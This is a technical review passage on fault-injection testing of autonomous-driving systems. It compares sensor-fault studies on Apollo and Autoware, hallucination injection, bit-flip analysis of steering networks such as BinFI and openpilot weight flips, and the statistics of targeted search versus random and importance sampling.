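A single fault-free drive can't rule out that a violation seen with a fault happened by chance. Suppose Apollo broke a rule at random in 1% of drives, and FADE tried 40 versions of a fault. The probability of at least one violation unrelated to the fault would be about one in three. FADE reduces this problem by treating a fault as dangerous in a scenario only if violations occur with more than five versions, which would almost never happen by chance alone.

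### Which sensor faults made Apollo unsafe

Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times and varied the scenarios each time. The table gives the average number of violations for each fault type. The paper does not define these numbers clearly, but each is probably the number of scenarios out of 100 in which the fault was dangerous.

| Camera fault | Violations | LiDAR fault | Violations |
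|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Tilt | 95.0 |
| Colour noise | 33.3 | Displacement | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Dirt or rain on the surface | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Crosstalk | 78.6 |
| Mud | 24.9 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow | 22.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |
| White balance shift | 9.4 | | |
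| Seven other types | 0.2 to 2.7 | | |

Even the least harmful LiDAR fault caused more violations than the most harmful camera fault. Tilting the LiDAR was the most dangerous fault, while tilting the camera almost never mattered. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on the LiDAR for the distance and position of obstacles and uses the camera mainly to classify them. Sensor fusion can therefore use LiDAR data to compensate for a misaligned camera, but not the other way around.

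A LiDAR can't check colour. White balance shifts caused violations in only two situations, both involving traffic lights. When the shift gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo misclassified green lights as red and stopped at the intersection. When the tint was yellowish, it misclassified yellow lights as green and drove on.

The ranking also depends on how severe the engineers allow each fault to become. The search looks for the worst version of a fault within the allowed range, so camera tilt might have looked more dangerous with a wider range. Tian and colleagues list parameter ranges as a possible weakness of the study and plan to examine them.

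They also suggest that Apollo handles an ageing LiDAR better because it can adapt as the sensor deteriorates. The experiment does not test this, since each simulated drive is far too short for a sensor to age. Lost beams and circuit noise still caused violations in more than half of the scenarios, if the numbers refer to scenarios.

Most of the violations may not have been crashes. The paper does not separate cars that stop safely but never reach their destination from cars that hit a pedestrian, and counts both equally as violations. Tian and colleagues leave the severity of the violations to future work.

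#### Faults with a shared cause

Combining faults did not always add many violations. When both sensors were tilted and displaced, the average was 95.9 violations, hardly more than the 95.0 for LiDAR tilt alone. Either sensor could often fill in data that the other had lost, but not when strong light blinded both at once. Tian and colleagues found that violations then became significantly more frequent.

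#### Comparison with other fault models

Tian and colleagues also tested 12 kinds of corruption from an existing sensor fusion benchmark, using the same scenarios and genetic search. FADE's overexposure fault caused 28.1 violations on average, while the benchmark's brighter images caused 9.6. FADE's electromagnetic interference fault caused 87.4, compared with 60.5 for the benchmark's closest equivalent. Darkness and mist rarely caused violations with either set of faults.

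Both sets used the same search, so the difference must come from the faults. FADE's faults may be more realistic or just more severe, and the comparison can't show which.

### What the genetic search added

To measure how much the genetic search helped, Tian and colleagues compared it with random sampling of fault parameters. Both methods used the same scenarios and tried the same number of faults in each, and the researchers again repeated the experiment ten times. The genetic search found more violations for every LiDAR fault, and in every run it found more types of dangerous camera fault. Random sampling still identified every type of LiDAR fault that could cause violations. The paper plots the results but does not give the counts.

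This is a fairer test than most comparisons with random injection, because only the method of choosing parameters changes. But requiring more than five violations may favour the genetic search. Once it finds one dangerous version, it generates similar ones and can quickly pass the threshold, whereas random sampling has to find each one independently.

For example, suppose 10% of the possible versions of a fault are dangerous in some scenario, and each method tries 40 versions. Random sampling would find at least one dangerous version about 99% of the time, but more than five only about 21% of the time. If the same threshold applied to both methods, random sampling would have been counted as failing in many scenarios where it found a real problem. The paper does not report how many versions each search tried, so the size of this effect is unknown.

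### Tests on a real Apollo vehicle

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a small autonomous vehicle that had one camera and a 32-beam LiDAR and ran Apollo 6.0. They chose faults that had often caused violations in simulation and that they could imitate without damaging the sensors. For each fault, they picked ten violations, one from each repeat of the simulation experiment, and made this selection five times.

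| Fault | How they imitated it | Average share reproduced | Range over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Sheets of paper | 60% | 50–70% |
| Mud on the lens | Coloured confetti | 62% | 50–70% |
| LiDAR tilt | Changing the sensor's angle | 82% | 70–90% |
| LiDAR displacement | Moving the sensor's mount | 80% | 70–90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | High-intensity flashlight | 92% | 80–100% |

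About 188 of 250 violations (75%) were reproduced on the vehicle. The faults that were more dangerous in simulation were also easier to reproduce, which is good evidence that their effects were not just products of the simulator.

For safety, the researchers used cardboard boxes instead of pedestrians and other vehicles. A box may be harder to recognise than a person or a car, and it doesn't move like one. The paper also reports no fault-free drives on the real vehicle, although such drives were central to the simulated tests, so some of the 188 violations could have happened without the fault. The researchers didn't test faults that were harmless in simulation, so the experiment provides no evidence about any dangerous faults that FADE missed.

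### Sensor failures in Autoware

In *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, Matos, Durães and Cunha (2025) used a much simpler design to test Autoware in the CARLA simulator. They tried every combination of five sensor signals, two fault types and five starting points on one urban route (50 runs), rather than searching for faults or choosing them at random. The starting points included a stop sign, a right turn and a pedestrian crossing.

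Their injector changed the sensor data on its way from CARLA to Autoware. It either stopped a signal or added severe noise, and the fault lasted until the end of the drive. For LiDAR, severe noise meant errors of 2–10% of the distance to each point, or up to 5 metres for an object 50 metres away. They injected no camera faults because the camera did not work in their version of Autoware.

| Signal | Lost completely (5 runs) | Severe noise (5 runs) |
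|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| Gyroscope (rate of turning) | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 timeout, 1 departure from the lane or route |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |

A timeout means the car failed to finish within three minutes but did not crash or leave its lane. Matos and colleagues treat this as a safe failure, but FADE would count it as a violation because the car did not reach its destination. Under FADE's rules, both kinds of LiDAR fault would have caused violations in all five runs, although only complete signal loss caused collisions.

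Losing the signal was more harmful than noise for the LiDAR, but noise was more harmful for the gyroscope. Without LiDAR data, Autoware kept driving until it hit something, whereas severe noise made it stop. The gyroscope helps Autoware estimate its heading between position fixes, which come from matching LiDAR scans to a map. If the gyroscope stops sending data, Autoware's Kalman filter relies on the scans, but if the data are noisy, the filter keeps using them and the estimated heading becomes wrong. Tests that only switched sensors off would not have revealed this error.

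The faults that proved harmless on this route might be harmful on another. Buildings and other fixed objects gave the LiDAR plenty to match against the map, so Autoware hardly needed satellite positioning. Matos and colleagues point out that satellite positioning could matter more on an open highway. The amount of satellite noise is also unclear, because they describe an error of 0.0002 degrees as about 10 metres, but in latitude it is about 22 metres.

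Before injecting faults, the researchers ran 25 drives with normal sensor noise, and Autoware completed them all. They also repeated the gyroscope noise five times at each starting point. All 25 extra runs failed, with 14 collisions, 6 timeouts and 5 departures from the lane or route. The kind of failure varied even when the fault began at the same place.

The other combinations had only one run each. All ten runs with satellite faults succeeded, for example, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). A fixed list makes it easy to compare sensors, but this one covered only two levels of damage per signal and could not be used to find how much noise Autoware can tolerate.

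### False perceptions, whatever their source

A self-driving system can fail to detect a car because of a dirty sensor, a software bug or a poorly trained neural network. If these faults produce the same perception output, the planner receives the same false information. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) therefore inject the false output directly and call it a hallucination.

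A simulated car has to cross a one-way street while five vehicles with the right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. A simple controller looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The fault injector can change the controller's input in six ways: delete a vehicle, add a nonexistent one, hide everything in part of the field of view, shift vehicles' distances, rotate their positions, or delay the information.

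This study also uses no search. It tests every combination of 20 settings of these hallucinations, five probabilities from 1% to 50%, and two durations, permanent and intermittent. A permanent hallucination has one chance to begin, at the start of the drive, and if it does, it lasts until the end. An intermittent one has a new chance in every controller cycle, about 70 times a second. Nascimento and colleagues ran each of the 200 combinations about 50 times. With 8,695 baseline runs, this made 18,356 valid simulations.

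The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with the injector on as in the baseline. The printed statistics imply that about 1.3% of baseline runs and 3.9% of the others ended in a collision. The effect differed by type:

| Hallucination | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 |
| Invented vehicle | 2.23 |
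| Delay | 1.81 |
| Shifted distances | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

These averages understate the danger of a hallucination that occurs. The average probability of occurrence was 18%, so no hallucination occurred in about 82% of the runs assigned a "permanent" hallucination. If those runs had the baseline collision rate, about a fifth of the runs in which a permanent hallucination occurred must have ended in a collision.

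The details of a hallucination mattered as much as its type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds, in which a vehicle at 54 km/h travels almost 9 metres, tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. Deleting or inventing the first vehicle raised the odds about sixfold, but doing the same with the third vehicle lowered them to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the intersection's layout and the timing of the traffic, so the hallucinations could rank differently at another intersection.

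The study also measured how close the car came to other vehicles. The average minimum distance fell from 8.62 metres in the baseline runs to 7.02 metres in the others, but some of the drop probably came from another difference between the two sets of runs. The drop was 1.62 metres when the probability of a hallucination was 1% and 1.77 metres when it was 50%. At 1%, about 99% of the runs set up for a permanent hallucination contained none, so their average should have barely changed.

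The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of a hallucination, from no significant change at 1% and 5% to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the hallucinations actually occurred.

Researchers who inject errors after perception can run thousands of trials on a laptop and study errors whose causes are still unknown. But unlike FADE's errors, these bypass fusion and tracking, so a high collision rate when vehicles are missed does not show how often a damaged sensor would cause the system to miss them.

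## Which bits in a driving neural network are dangerous to flip?

A single bit flip in the neural network that processes camera images can cause a perception module to fail to detect a vehicle. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) reports that one flip in an object detector can produce more than 100 false objects in an image or remove about 90% of the real ones. Most flips have no such effect. The outcome depends largely on which bit flips and what number it belongs to, so a fault injector doesn't need to test every bit.

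### How one bit changes a number

In a fixed-point number, each bit is worth twice as much as the one to its right. One 32-bit format has a sign bit, 21 integer bits and 10 fraction bits, so flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1/1024, while flipping the highest integer bit changes it by 1,048,576.

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation. The common 32-bit format has a sign bit, eight bits for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m, known as the mantissa:

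value = ± (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127)

The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping one bit of 0.5 has these effects:

| Format | Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.501 |
| Fixed-point | Bit worth 16 | 16.5 |
| Fixed-point | Highest whole-number bit | 1,048,576.5 |
| Floating-point | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
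| Floating-point | Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Floating-point | Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Floating-point | Second-highest exponent bit | 0.00000000000000000003 |
| Floating-point | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping a higher bit usually does more damage, except for the second-highest exponent bit. That bit usually holds a 1, so flipping it shrinks the number almost to zero, and losing one small value often has little effect on the network. For a stored value of 2.5, the highest exponent bit is a 1, so flipping that bit also gives almost zero.

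In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped the same bit in many different values in a small image classifier. Accuracy barely changed for some ranges of values and dropped sharply for others.

### Binary search over the bits of one value

*BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the ordering of bits to build a faster injector. Its fault model covers brief faults in a processor's arithmetic units. The injector flips one bit in the result of one network operation, and the rest of the network runs normally. A bit is critical if flipping it makes the network's output wrong, for example by changing a steering angle by more than a set threshold. Flipping a critical bit may not cause a critical fault.

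BinFI relies on the fact that many network operations are monotonic, meaning that their output never changes direction as the input grows. Multiplying by a weight turns a disturbance of 8 into a larger error than a disturbance of 4. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it preserves the order as well. If every operation between the fault and the output behaves like this, then

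|E(x)| ≥ |E(y)| whenever x > y > 0 or x < y < 0

where x and y are the changes that two different flips make to the same value, and E is the resulting error in the output. Chen and colleagues apply the rule only to disturbances well away from zero.

Suppose a value in a steering network has seven bits that hold 0, worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. For illustration, let each unit of disturbance shift the steering angle by 0.7 degrees, and let the threshold be 5 degrees. The search takes three steps:

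1. BinFI flips the middle bit, worth 8. The angle changes by 5.6 degrees, so this bit is critical. The bits worth 16, 32 and 64 must be critical too, and BinFI does not test them.
2. It flips the bit worth 2. The angle changes by 1.4 degrees, so this bit and the one worth 1 are harmless.
3. It flips the bit worth 4. The angle changes by 2.8 degrees, which is also harmless, so the boundary lies between 4 and 8.

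BinFI then runs a separate search over the bits that hold 1, because flipping those lowers a positive value instead of raising it. This should also let BinFI handle the floating-point exception above, although Chen and colleagues used fixed-point numbers in their main evaluation.

### Where the ordering breaks down

A disturbance can reach the output by two routes that partly cancel. Chen and colleagues give the example

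E(x) = 2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

A disturbance of 2 gives an error of 2 − 2 = 0, while a disturbance of 0.5 gives −0.5. After testing the larger disturbance, BinFI would wrongly classify the smaller one as harmless. Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, can produce this kind of reversal. Chen and colleagues argue that the reversals mostly affect small disturbances, which seldom matter.

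Some operations break the rule more seriously. Local response normalization, a technique from older image networks, scales each value by its neighbours, so a larger input can produce a smaller output. In a network with this operation, BinFI found 98.8% of the critical bits, but only 76.4% of the bits it labelled critical were actually critical. With Swish, an activation function that dips slightly before it rises, the figures were 98.9% and 97.3%.

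Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) caution in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* that BinFI and similar methods do not carry over easily to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. They note that researchers designed these methods mainly for classifiers with simpler layers.

### What BinFI found in steering networks

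Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including two that steer a car from camera images: NVIDIA's DAVE and a steering model from Comma.ai, the company behind openpilot. The images came from a camera behind the windscreen of a car in California. A dangerous steering error had no accepted definition, so they tried thresholds of 5, 30 and 60 degrees. They also tested VGG11 on traffic signs and VGG16 on pictures of vehicles, where any misclassification counted.

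Every bit in the chosen operations was flipped, one at a time, for ten images per network to find out which bits were truly critical. Recall is the share of these critical bits that a method finds.

| Network | Threshold | Bits that were critical | BinFI recall | Random recall, same number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 5° | 52.9% | 99.6% | 18.8% |
| DAVE | 30° | 48.8% | 99.8% | 18.8% |
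| DAVE | 60° | 40.9% | 99.9% | 19.0% |
| Comma.ai | 5° | 41.7% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| Comma.ai | 30° | 32.9% | 98.7% | 17.8% |
| Comma.ai | 60° | 27.2% | 99.99% | 17.8% |
| VGG11 | Wrong class | 18.0% | 99.99% | 15.6% |
| VGG16 | Wrong class | 9.1% | 98.9% | 17.0% |

Precision, the share of flagged bits that were critical, was above 99% for all four networks. BinFI needed about 20% as many tests as exhaustive injection, and this percentage falls as the numbers get longer. In one test on VGG11, it fell from 28% for 16-bit numbers to 10% for 64-bit numbers.

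Random injection did poorly even when it ran more tests than BinFI. It found about 39% of the critical bits with half as many tests as exhaustive injection, and 63% with the same number. These percentages follow from drawing bits with replacement and don't depend on the networks. If an injector makes N random draws from N bits, it misses each bit with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. An injector that never repeated a bit would have found all the critical bits with as many tests as exhaustive injection. With as many tests as BinFI, it would have found about 20%, which is the fair figure to compare with BinFI's more than 98%.

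Critical bits were also common. In DAVE, about half of random flips changed the steering by more than 5 degrees, so random injection is enough to find an example. BinFI is useful for mapping nearly all of them. The number format probably accounts for much of the high rate. It can hold whole numbers up to about two million, but the values inside a network are usually much smaller, so flipping many of the upper bits produces values far outside the normal range.

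With a recall of 99.6%, BinFI missed about 10,000 critical bits in DAVE at the 5-degree threshold. It also has to search every value separately. One VGG16 operation produces over three million values, and Chen and colleagues estimated that exhaustive injection would take more than 276,525 hours for a single image. BinFI would take a fifth of that, which is still over six years on the same hardware, so they tested only the first 100 values.

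Random injection is the better choice for estimating what share of all flips is critical. For DAVE at 5 degrees, a random sample a twentieth the size of the exhaustive campaign came within 0.12 percentage points of the true rate. Bires and colleagues have since reduced the number of injections needed for such estimates by sampling more heavily from ranges of values that are common and whose response to a flip is hard to predict. Across their image classifiers, the average reduction was a factor of 44.9 for faults in intermediate values and 11.2 for faults in weights.

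### From a wrong steering angle to a collision

Chen and colleagues judged each flip by the network's output for one image, without using that output to control a car. A fault in an arithmetic unit usually affects only one output, and the network computes a new one from the next camera frame.

In a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, a flip that changes the steering-wheel angle by 60 degrees turns the front wheels by 4 degrees. If the error lasted one frame at 30 frames a second, the car would move only about 3 millimetres sideways and turn by 0.7 degrees, even if the wheels responded instantly. It would then drift sideways at about 19 centimetres a second until the network corrected its heading. If the error lasted a full second, the car would move about 2.8 metres sideways and probably leave its lane. The flip is critical by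 BinFI's strictest threshold in both cases, but only the longer error is likely to cause a collision.

Measures of network error can also understate the danger, because an average over many frames can hide the few errors that end a drive. Huang and Liu (2023), in *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving*, point out that mistaking a red light for green and a green light for red lower a classifier's accuracy equally but have very different consequences on the road. They flipped random bits in the inputs, weights and intermediate values of an end-to-end driving network while it drove 100 simulated missions. As they raised the flip rate, the network's average error rose gradually, but the driving results changed much more sharply and varied widely between missions.

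### Corrupted weights and repeated errors

A flipped weight is more dangerous than a brief arithmetic error because the network keeps using it. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, flipped two bits in a single weight before each simulated drive. They chose the weight at random or from those that their Taylor criterion ranked as most important:

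importance = (g × w)²

where w is the weight and g is the rate at which the network's error changes with it. For openpilot on a curved road, the results were:

| Outcome | No fault | Random weight | One of the top 50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed a lane line | 10% | 23.4% | 62.5% |
| Hazard (followed too closely or left the lane at speed) | 0% | 2.6% | 22.7% |
| Collision | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
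| Handed control to the driver | 0% | 21.4% | 18.3% |

Few Openpilot drives ended in a collision, even with a lasting fault in an important weight. Openpilot often detected that it could not plan a feasible path and returned control to the driver, so the low collision rates depend on a driver who is ready to take over. Learning by Cheating, the research agent in the same study, had no such checks, and every hazard became a collision. Faults in random weights caused collisions in 5.9% of its drives, and faults in the top 50 weights caused them in 14%.

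That agent has separate branches for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane, so a flipped weight in one branch has no effect while the agent is using another. In one drive, a fault in the left-turn branch misplaced one of the five points that mark the car's intended path. The car turned too wide and hit a wall.

When Schmedding and colleagues compared types of flip in this agent, single exponent flips caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single mantissa flips. Random bit positions can explain this order, because they would put at least one flipped bit in the exponent in about 59% of triple flips and 44% of double flips.

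The importance score doesn't indicate which bit of a weight to flip. In one comparison from their 2026 openpilot experiments, Zhao and colleagues also drew from the top 50 weights but flipped only sign bits, and the hazard rates stayed at the fault-free level. The choice of bit may explain most of the difference from the 22.7% above, though the traffic and the fault injection method also differed.

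The paper's own search starts with the 100 most important weights and tests individual bits on recorded driving data. It keeps the flip that pushes the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forward or to the left, then searches for a second flip to combine with it. Nearly all the selected bits were in the exponent or sign. In closed-loop simulation, activating these pairs at a random moment made the car leave its lane in 68% of runs and caused side collisions in 59%. Choosing a dangerous moment raised these rates only to 76% and 61%. Timing made less difference here than in the DriveFI study, probably because a corrupted weight stays in place until a dangerous moment arrives.

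There are about 2.9 billion possible double flips in openpilot, counting each pair of bits within a single weight once. Schmedding and colleagues give 5.8 billion because they count each pair twice. Zhao and colleagues cite them but quote 53 billion.

### Shorter numbers and newer networks

Newer driving networks often store their weights in fewer bits, which changes how much damage a flip can do. In the 16-bit format float16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. The same flip in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, gives 1.7 × 10³⁸ because bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format.

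Zhao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and uses float16. Across two scenarios, flipping the bits they selected made the car violate the safe following distance in 35% of runs and caused forward collisions in 27.5%. The car left its lane in half the runs but had no side collisions. The selected flips were still dangerous in the shorter format, but the smaller set of scenarios makes it hard to tell whether the format reduced the danger.

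*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compared number formats in language models. Integers tolerated flips best, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. In one float16 model that answered yes-or-no questions, flipping the highest exponent bit reduced accuracy from 84% to 63%, while flips in other positions left it between 80% and 93%. Some of that spread is probably noise, since it extends above the accuracy without faults.

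These results are relevant to vision-language models, which combine images with text and can also plan a car's actions. These models usually use layer normalization, which rescales a group of values by their current average and spread, so one enormous value can shrink all the others in its group. The networks that Chen and colleagues studied use batch normalization, which applies fixed constants while driving, so a larger disturbance going in stays larger coming out. BinFI's assumption may therefore not hold in vision-language models, and its high recall in steering networks is not evidence that the assumption holds there.

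No published closed-loop study seems to have tested accidental bit flips in the weights or calculations of a vision-language model that drives a car. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests such models with "bit errors", but these corrupt the text prompt. The closest evidence comes from *CREATE* (2026), which injected bit errors into the controllers of simulated agents that carry out tasks such as chopping down trees. Errors while an agent moved freely mostly sent it slightly off course, but errors at critical steps could make it misalign its strikes and fail the task.

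## How much better than random injection is targeted search?

BinFI's targeted search was far better than random injection at finding individual critical bits, but not always better at estimating their overall share. When Chen and colleagues estimated this share for Comma.ai's network at the 30-degree threshold, BinFI was off by 0.21 percentage points and an equally large random sample was off by 0.09.

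### Whether a dangerous fault exists, and how often one occurs

Targeted search is a fast way to prove that a dangerous fault exists, because one confirmed hazard is enough. It doesn't measure how often such faults occur. The 460 hazards that DriveFI confirmed could happen to a fleet of cars every week or once in a thousand years.

To estimate a frequency, engineers need to know how likely each fault is. Let p(f) be the probability that a fault, when one occurs, is fault f, and let h(f) be 1 if f causes a hazard and 0 if it does not. The probability that a fault causes a hazard is then

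P = Σ p(f) × h(f)

A targeted search looks for faults with h(f) = 1, regardless of p(f). If random injection draws each fault with probability p(f), the share of trials that end in a hazard directly estimates P.

This probability matters because safety standards limit how often a system may fail. Chen and colleagues cite a limit in ISO 26262 of 10 failures per billion hours of operation. If a car's processors suffer 20,000 bit flips in a billion hours, at most one flip in 2,000 (0.05%) may cause a failure. A list of dangerous flips cannot show whether the car meets this limit unless the list is complete and gives the probability of each flip.

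Work on simulation-based testing makes the same distinction. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) contrasts falsification, which looks for individual failures, with estimating failure probabilities. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for estimating probabilities because "correct" driving is too hard to define for a formal proof. Its example is a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. The paper estimates how often, in ordinary traffic, the time to collision falls below a safety threshold.

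### What a series of harmless trials shows

If each trial has a probability p of causing a hazard, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

In the DriveFI study, Jha and colleagues flipped processor bits in 2,400 DriveAV runs and saw no hazards. The true hazard rate could still be as high as 0.125%, or one flip in 800. The engineers in the example above would need about 6,000 harmless runs to show that the car meets the limit of one in 2,000. Even then, the result would apply only to the three freeway drives in the test.

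Probably few of the 2,400 flips tested the car at a dangerous moment. The paper reports no Bayesian search on DriveAV, so the number of critical scenes in its drives is unknown. If critical scenes were as common as in the Apollo drives (68 in 7,200), about 23 of the flips would have landed in one. Only 1.9% of all flips changed a command, so on average fewer than one of those 23 would have changed a command.

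For all 5,000 random experiments in the study, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.06%. This number is hard to interpret because the experiments mixed two stacks, several fault models and faults of different lengths. It is also valid only if there were no hazards, and the paper is inconsistent about whether faults held over many frames caused a few hazards.

### "561 against none"

The paper's abstract contrasts the 561 critical faults that DriveFI found in under four hours with the weeks of random injection that found none. Those 561 faults made up 0.19% of a list of 295,200, and the 460 that caused hazards in the simulator made up 0.16%. The second figure is more than twice the upper bound of 0.06% from the random experiments, so the two results would contradict each other if both methods had drawn from the same list. Random injection with 5,000 uniform draws from that list would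 have found about 8 hazards on average, and only about one in 2,400 such experiments would have found none.

The random experiments must therefore have tested mostly other faults. Nearly half of them flipped processor bits in DriveAV, where most flips never affect a command. The Bayesian search instead used false module outputs in Apollo, which masking inside the module could no longer stop.

The closest match is the set of random runs that Jha and colleagues used to train the network. They injected each of the same 41 fault types 20 to 50 times, each time in one randomly chosen scene, for a total of 820 to 2,050 runs. If these runs were spread evenly over the three Apollo drives, they should have produced 1.3 to 3.2 hazards on average. The probability of seeing none would be 28% for 820 runs and 4% for 2,050. This campaign may therefore have produced no hazards just because the sample was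 small.

### Recounting the speed-up

The reported 3,690-fold speed-up compares four hours of prediction with the 615 days it would take to simulate every fault in one scenario. Those four hours covered three scenarios, however, and don't include the 54 hours the simulator needed to confirm the results. Only the first row of the table below comes from the paper; the others are recalculated from its run times.

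| What the comparison includes | Simulating every fault | Bayesian search | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario, prediction only | 14,760 hours | 4 hours | 3,690 |
| One scenario, with replay | 14,760 hours | 58 hours | about 250 |
| Three scenarios, with replay | 44,280 hours | 58 hours | about 760 |
| Three scenarios, with replay and training | 44,280 hours | 181 to 981 hours | about 45 to 245 |

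The last row gives a range because it is uncertain how many training runs there were and whether the researchers repeated them in every scenario. At nine minutes each, 820 to 2,050 runs take 123 to 308 hours, or three times as long if they were repeated. Engineers could reuse the trained network in later campaigns, without repeating these runs, if it also worked for new drives with the same stack.

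The paper gives a second figure for the exhaustive search, 272 days. Dividing that by four hours gives a speed-up of 1,632, which is probably the source of the 1,600 in Jha's dissertation.

#### One example or a complete list

Few engineers would simulate every fault. Jha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that conventional fault injection uses samples and that 615 days is the worst case. It is fairer to compare targeted search with random draws from the same list, and the result depends on what the engineers want to find.

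Random injection is competitive with targeted search for finding a single dangerous fault. About one fault in 640 on the list caused a confirmed hazard, so random draws would take about 96 hours on average to find the first. DriveFI could find one within hours once its network was trained, but the training runs alone take at least 123 hours.

Random injection is impractical for finding all 460 hazards, because finding even half of them would mean testing about half the list of possible faults. But many of the hazards are probably variations on the same weakness, since all 460 occurred in 68 scenes. If they belonged to ten separate dangerous moments with 46 hazards each, random injection would need about 18,800 trials, or 117 days, to find at least one hazard from every moment. DriveFI would be about 50 times as fast if its training runs are not counted, and between 3 and 16 times as fast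 if they are.

DELFASE's advantage also grew with the number of critical faults required. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues found that its passive mode needed about as many trials as random injection to find up to 300 critical faults, but far fewer to find larger numbers.

Speed-ups from different papers are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Two 2026 papers both report a factor of 72, but they measure different things, and neither measures how much faster a search finds a collision. Yuan and Kurdahi cut the time needed to prepare tests for one type of fault by a factor of 72, compared with writing them by hand. Bires and colleagues need up to 72.1 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method to estimate a network's failure rate.

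### Importance sampling

Plain random sampling needs many trials to estimate how often rare hazards occur. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative error of 1% takes about 10 million samples. At nine minutes per Apollo drive, that would be 171 years of simulation.

Importance sampling needs fewer trials because it draws suspicious faults more often than they would naturally occur, then corrects for this in the calculation. If the tester draws fault f with probability q(f), a hazard caused by f counts with a weight of p(f)/q(f). The estimate from N trials is

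P̂ = (1/N) Σ h(fᵢ) × p(fᵢ)/q(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the fault in trial i. A fault that the tester draws 50 times too often therefore counts one-fiftieth as much.

Suppose a fault space contains 100,000 equally likely faults, of which 200 are dangerous, so the true hazard rate is 0.2%. A statistical model flags 1,000 faults as suspicious, and 160 of these really are dangerous. The tester doesn't know any of these numbers except the totals, and splits 1,000 trials equally between the flagged faults and the rest:

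| | Flagged faults | All other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Dangerous faults | 160 | 40 |
| Trials | 500 | 500 |
| Hazards found, on average | 80 | 0.2 |
| Weight of each hazard | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 0.16% | 0.04% |

The contributions add up to 0.2%, so the estimate is correct on average. Its standard error is 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for 1,000 plain random trials.

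This improvement is modest because the model missed 40 dangerous faults. In about four out of five campaigns, the tester would draw none of them and get an estimate near 0.16%. Drawing one would raise the estimate to about 0.36%. If the model had flagged all 200 dangerous faults, the standard error would be 0.02 percentage points, and plain sampling would need about 60,000 trials to match it. The value of importance sampling depends heavily on how many dangerous faults the search misses.

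The tester also cannot save effort by drawing only flagged faults, because the estimate would then settle at 0.16% and more trials would not correct it. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states the general condition that q must be above zero for every case that can occur and lead to an accident.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that an ideal q would eliminate sampling error. It would draw only dangerous faults, each in proportion to its natural probability, but a tester would already need to know the answer to construct it. Practical methods approximate the ideal by learning from known failures, and the survey notes that they need many of them. A targeted search could supply those failures.

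#### Combining search and sampling

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines the two approaches. It uses a learned model of the system to guide the search towards likely failures, and importance weights to estimate the failure probability from the results.

DriveFI's Bayesian network could guide sampling in the same way. Testers could sample faults more often the lower their predicted safety potential, while keeping a small chance of selecting any other fault. Jha and colleagues similarly suggest injecting random processor faults only in the critical scenes. That would show how vulnerable the processor is in those scenes. Estimating an overall rate would also require some trials in the remaining 99% of scenes, with the results from each group weighted by its share of the drive.

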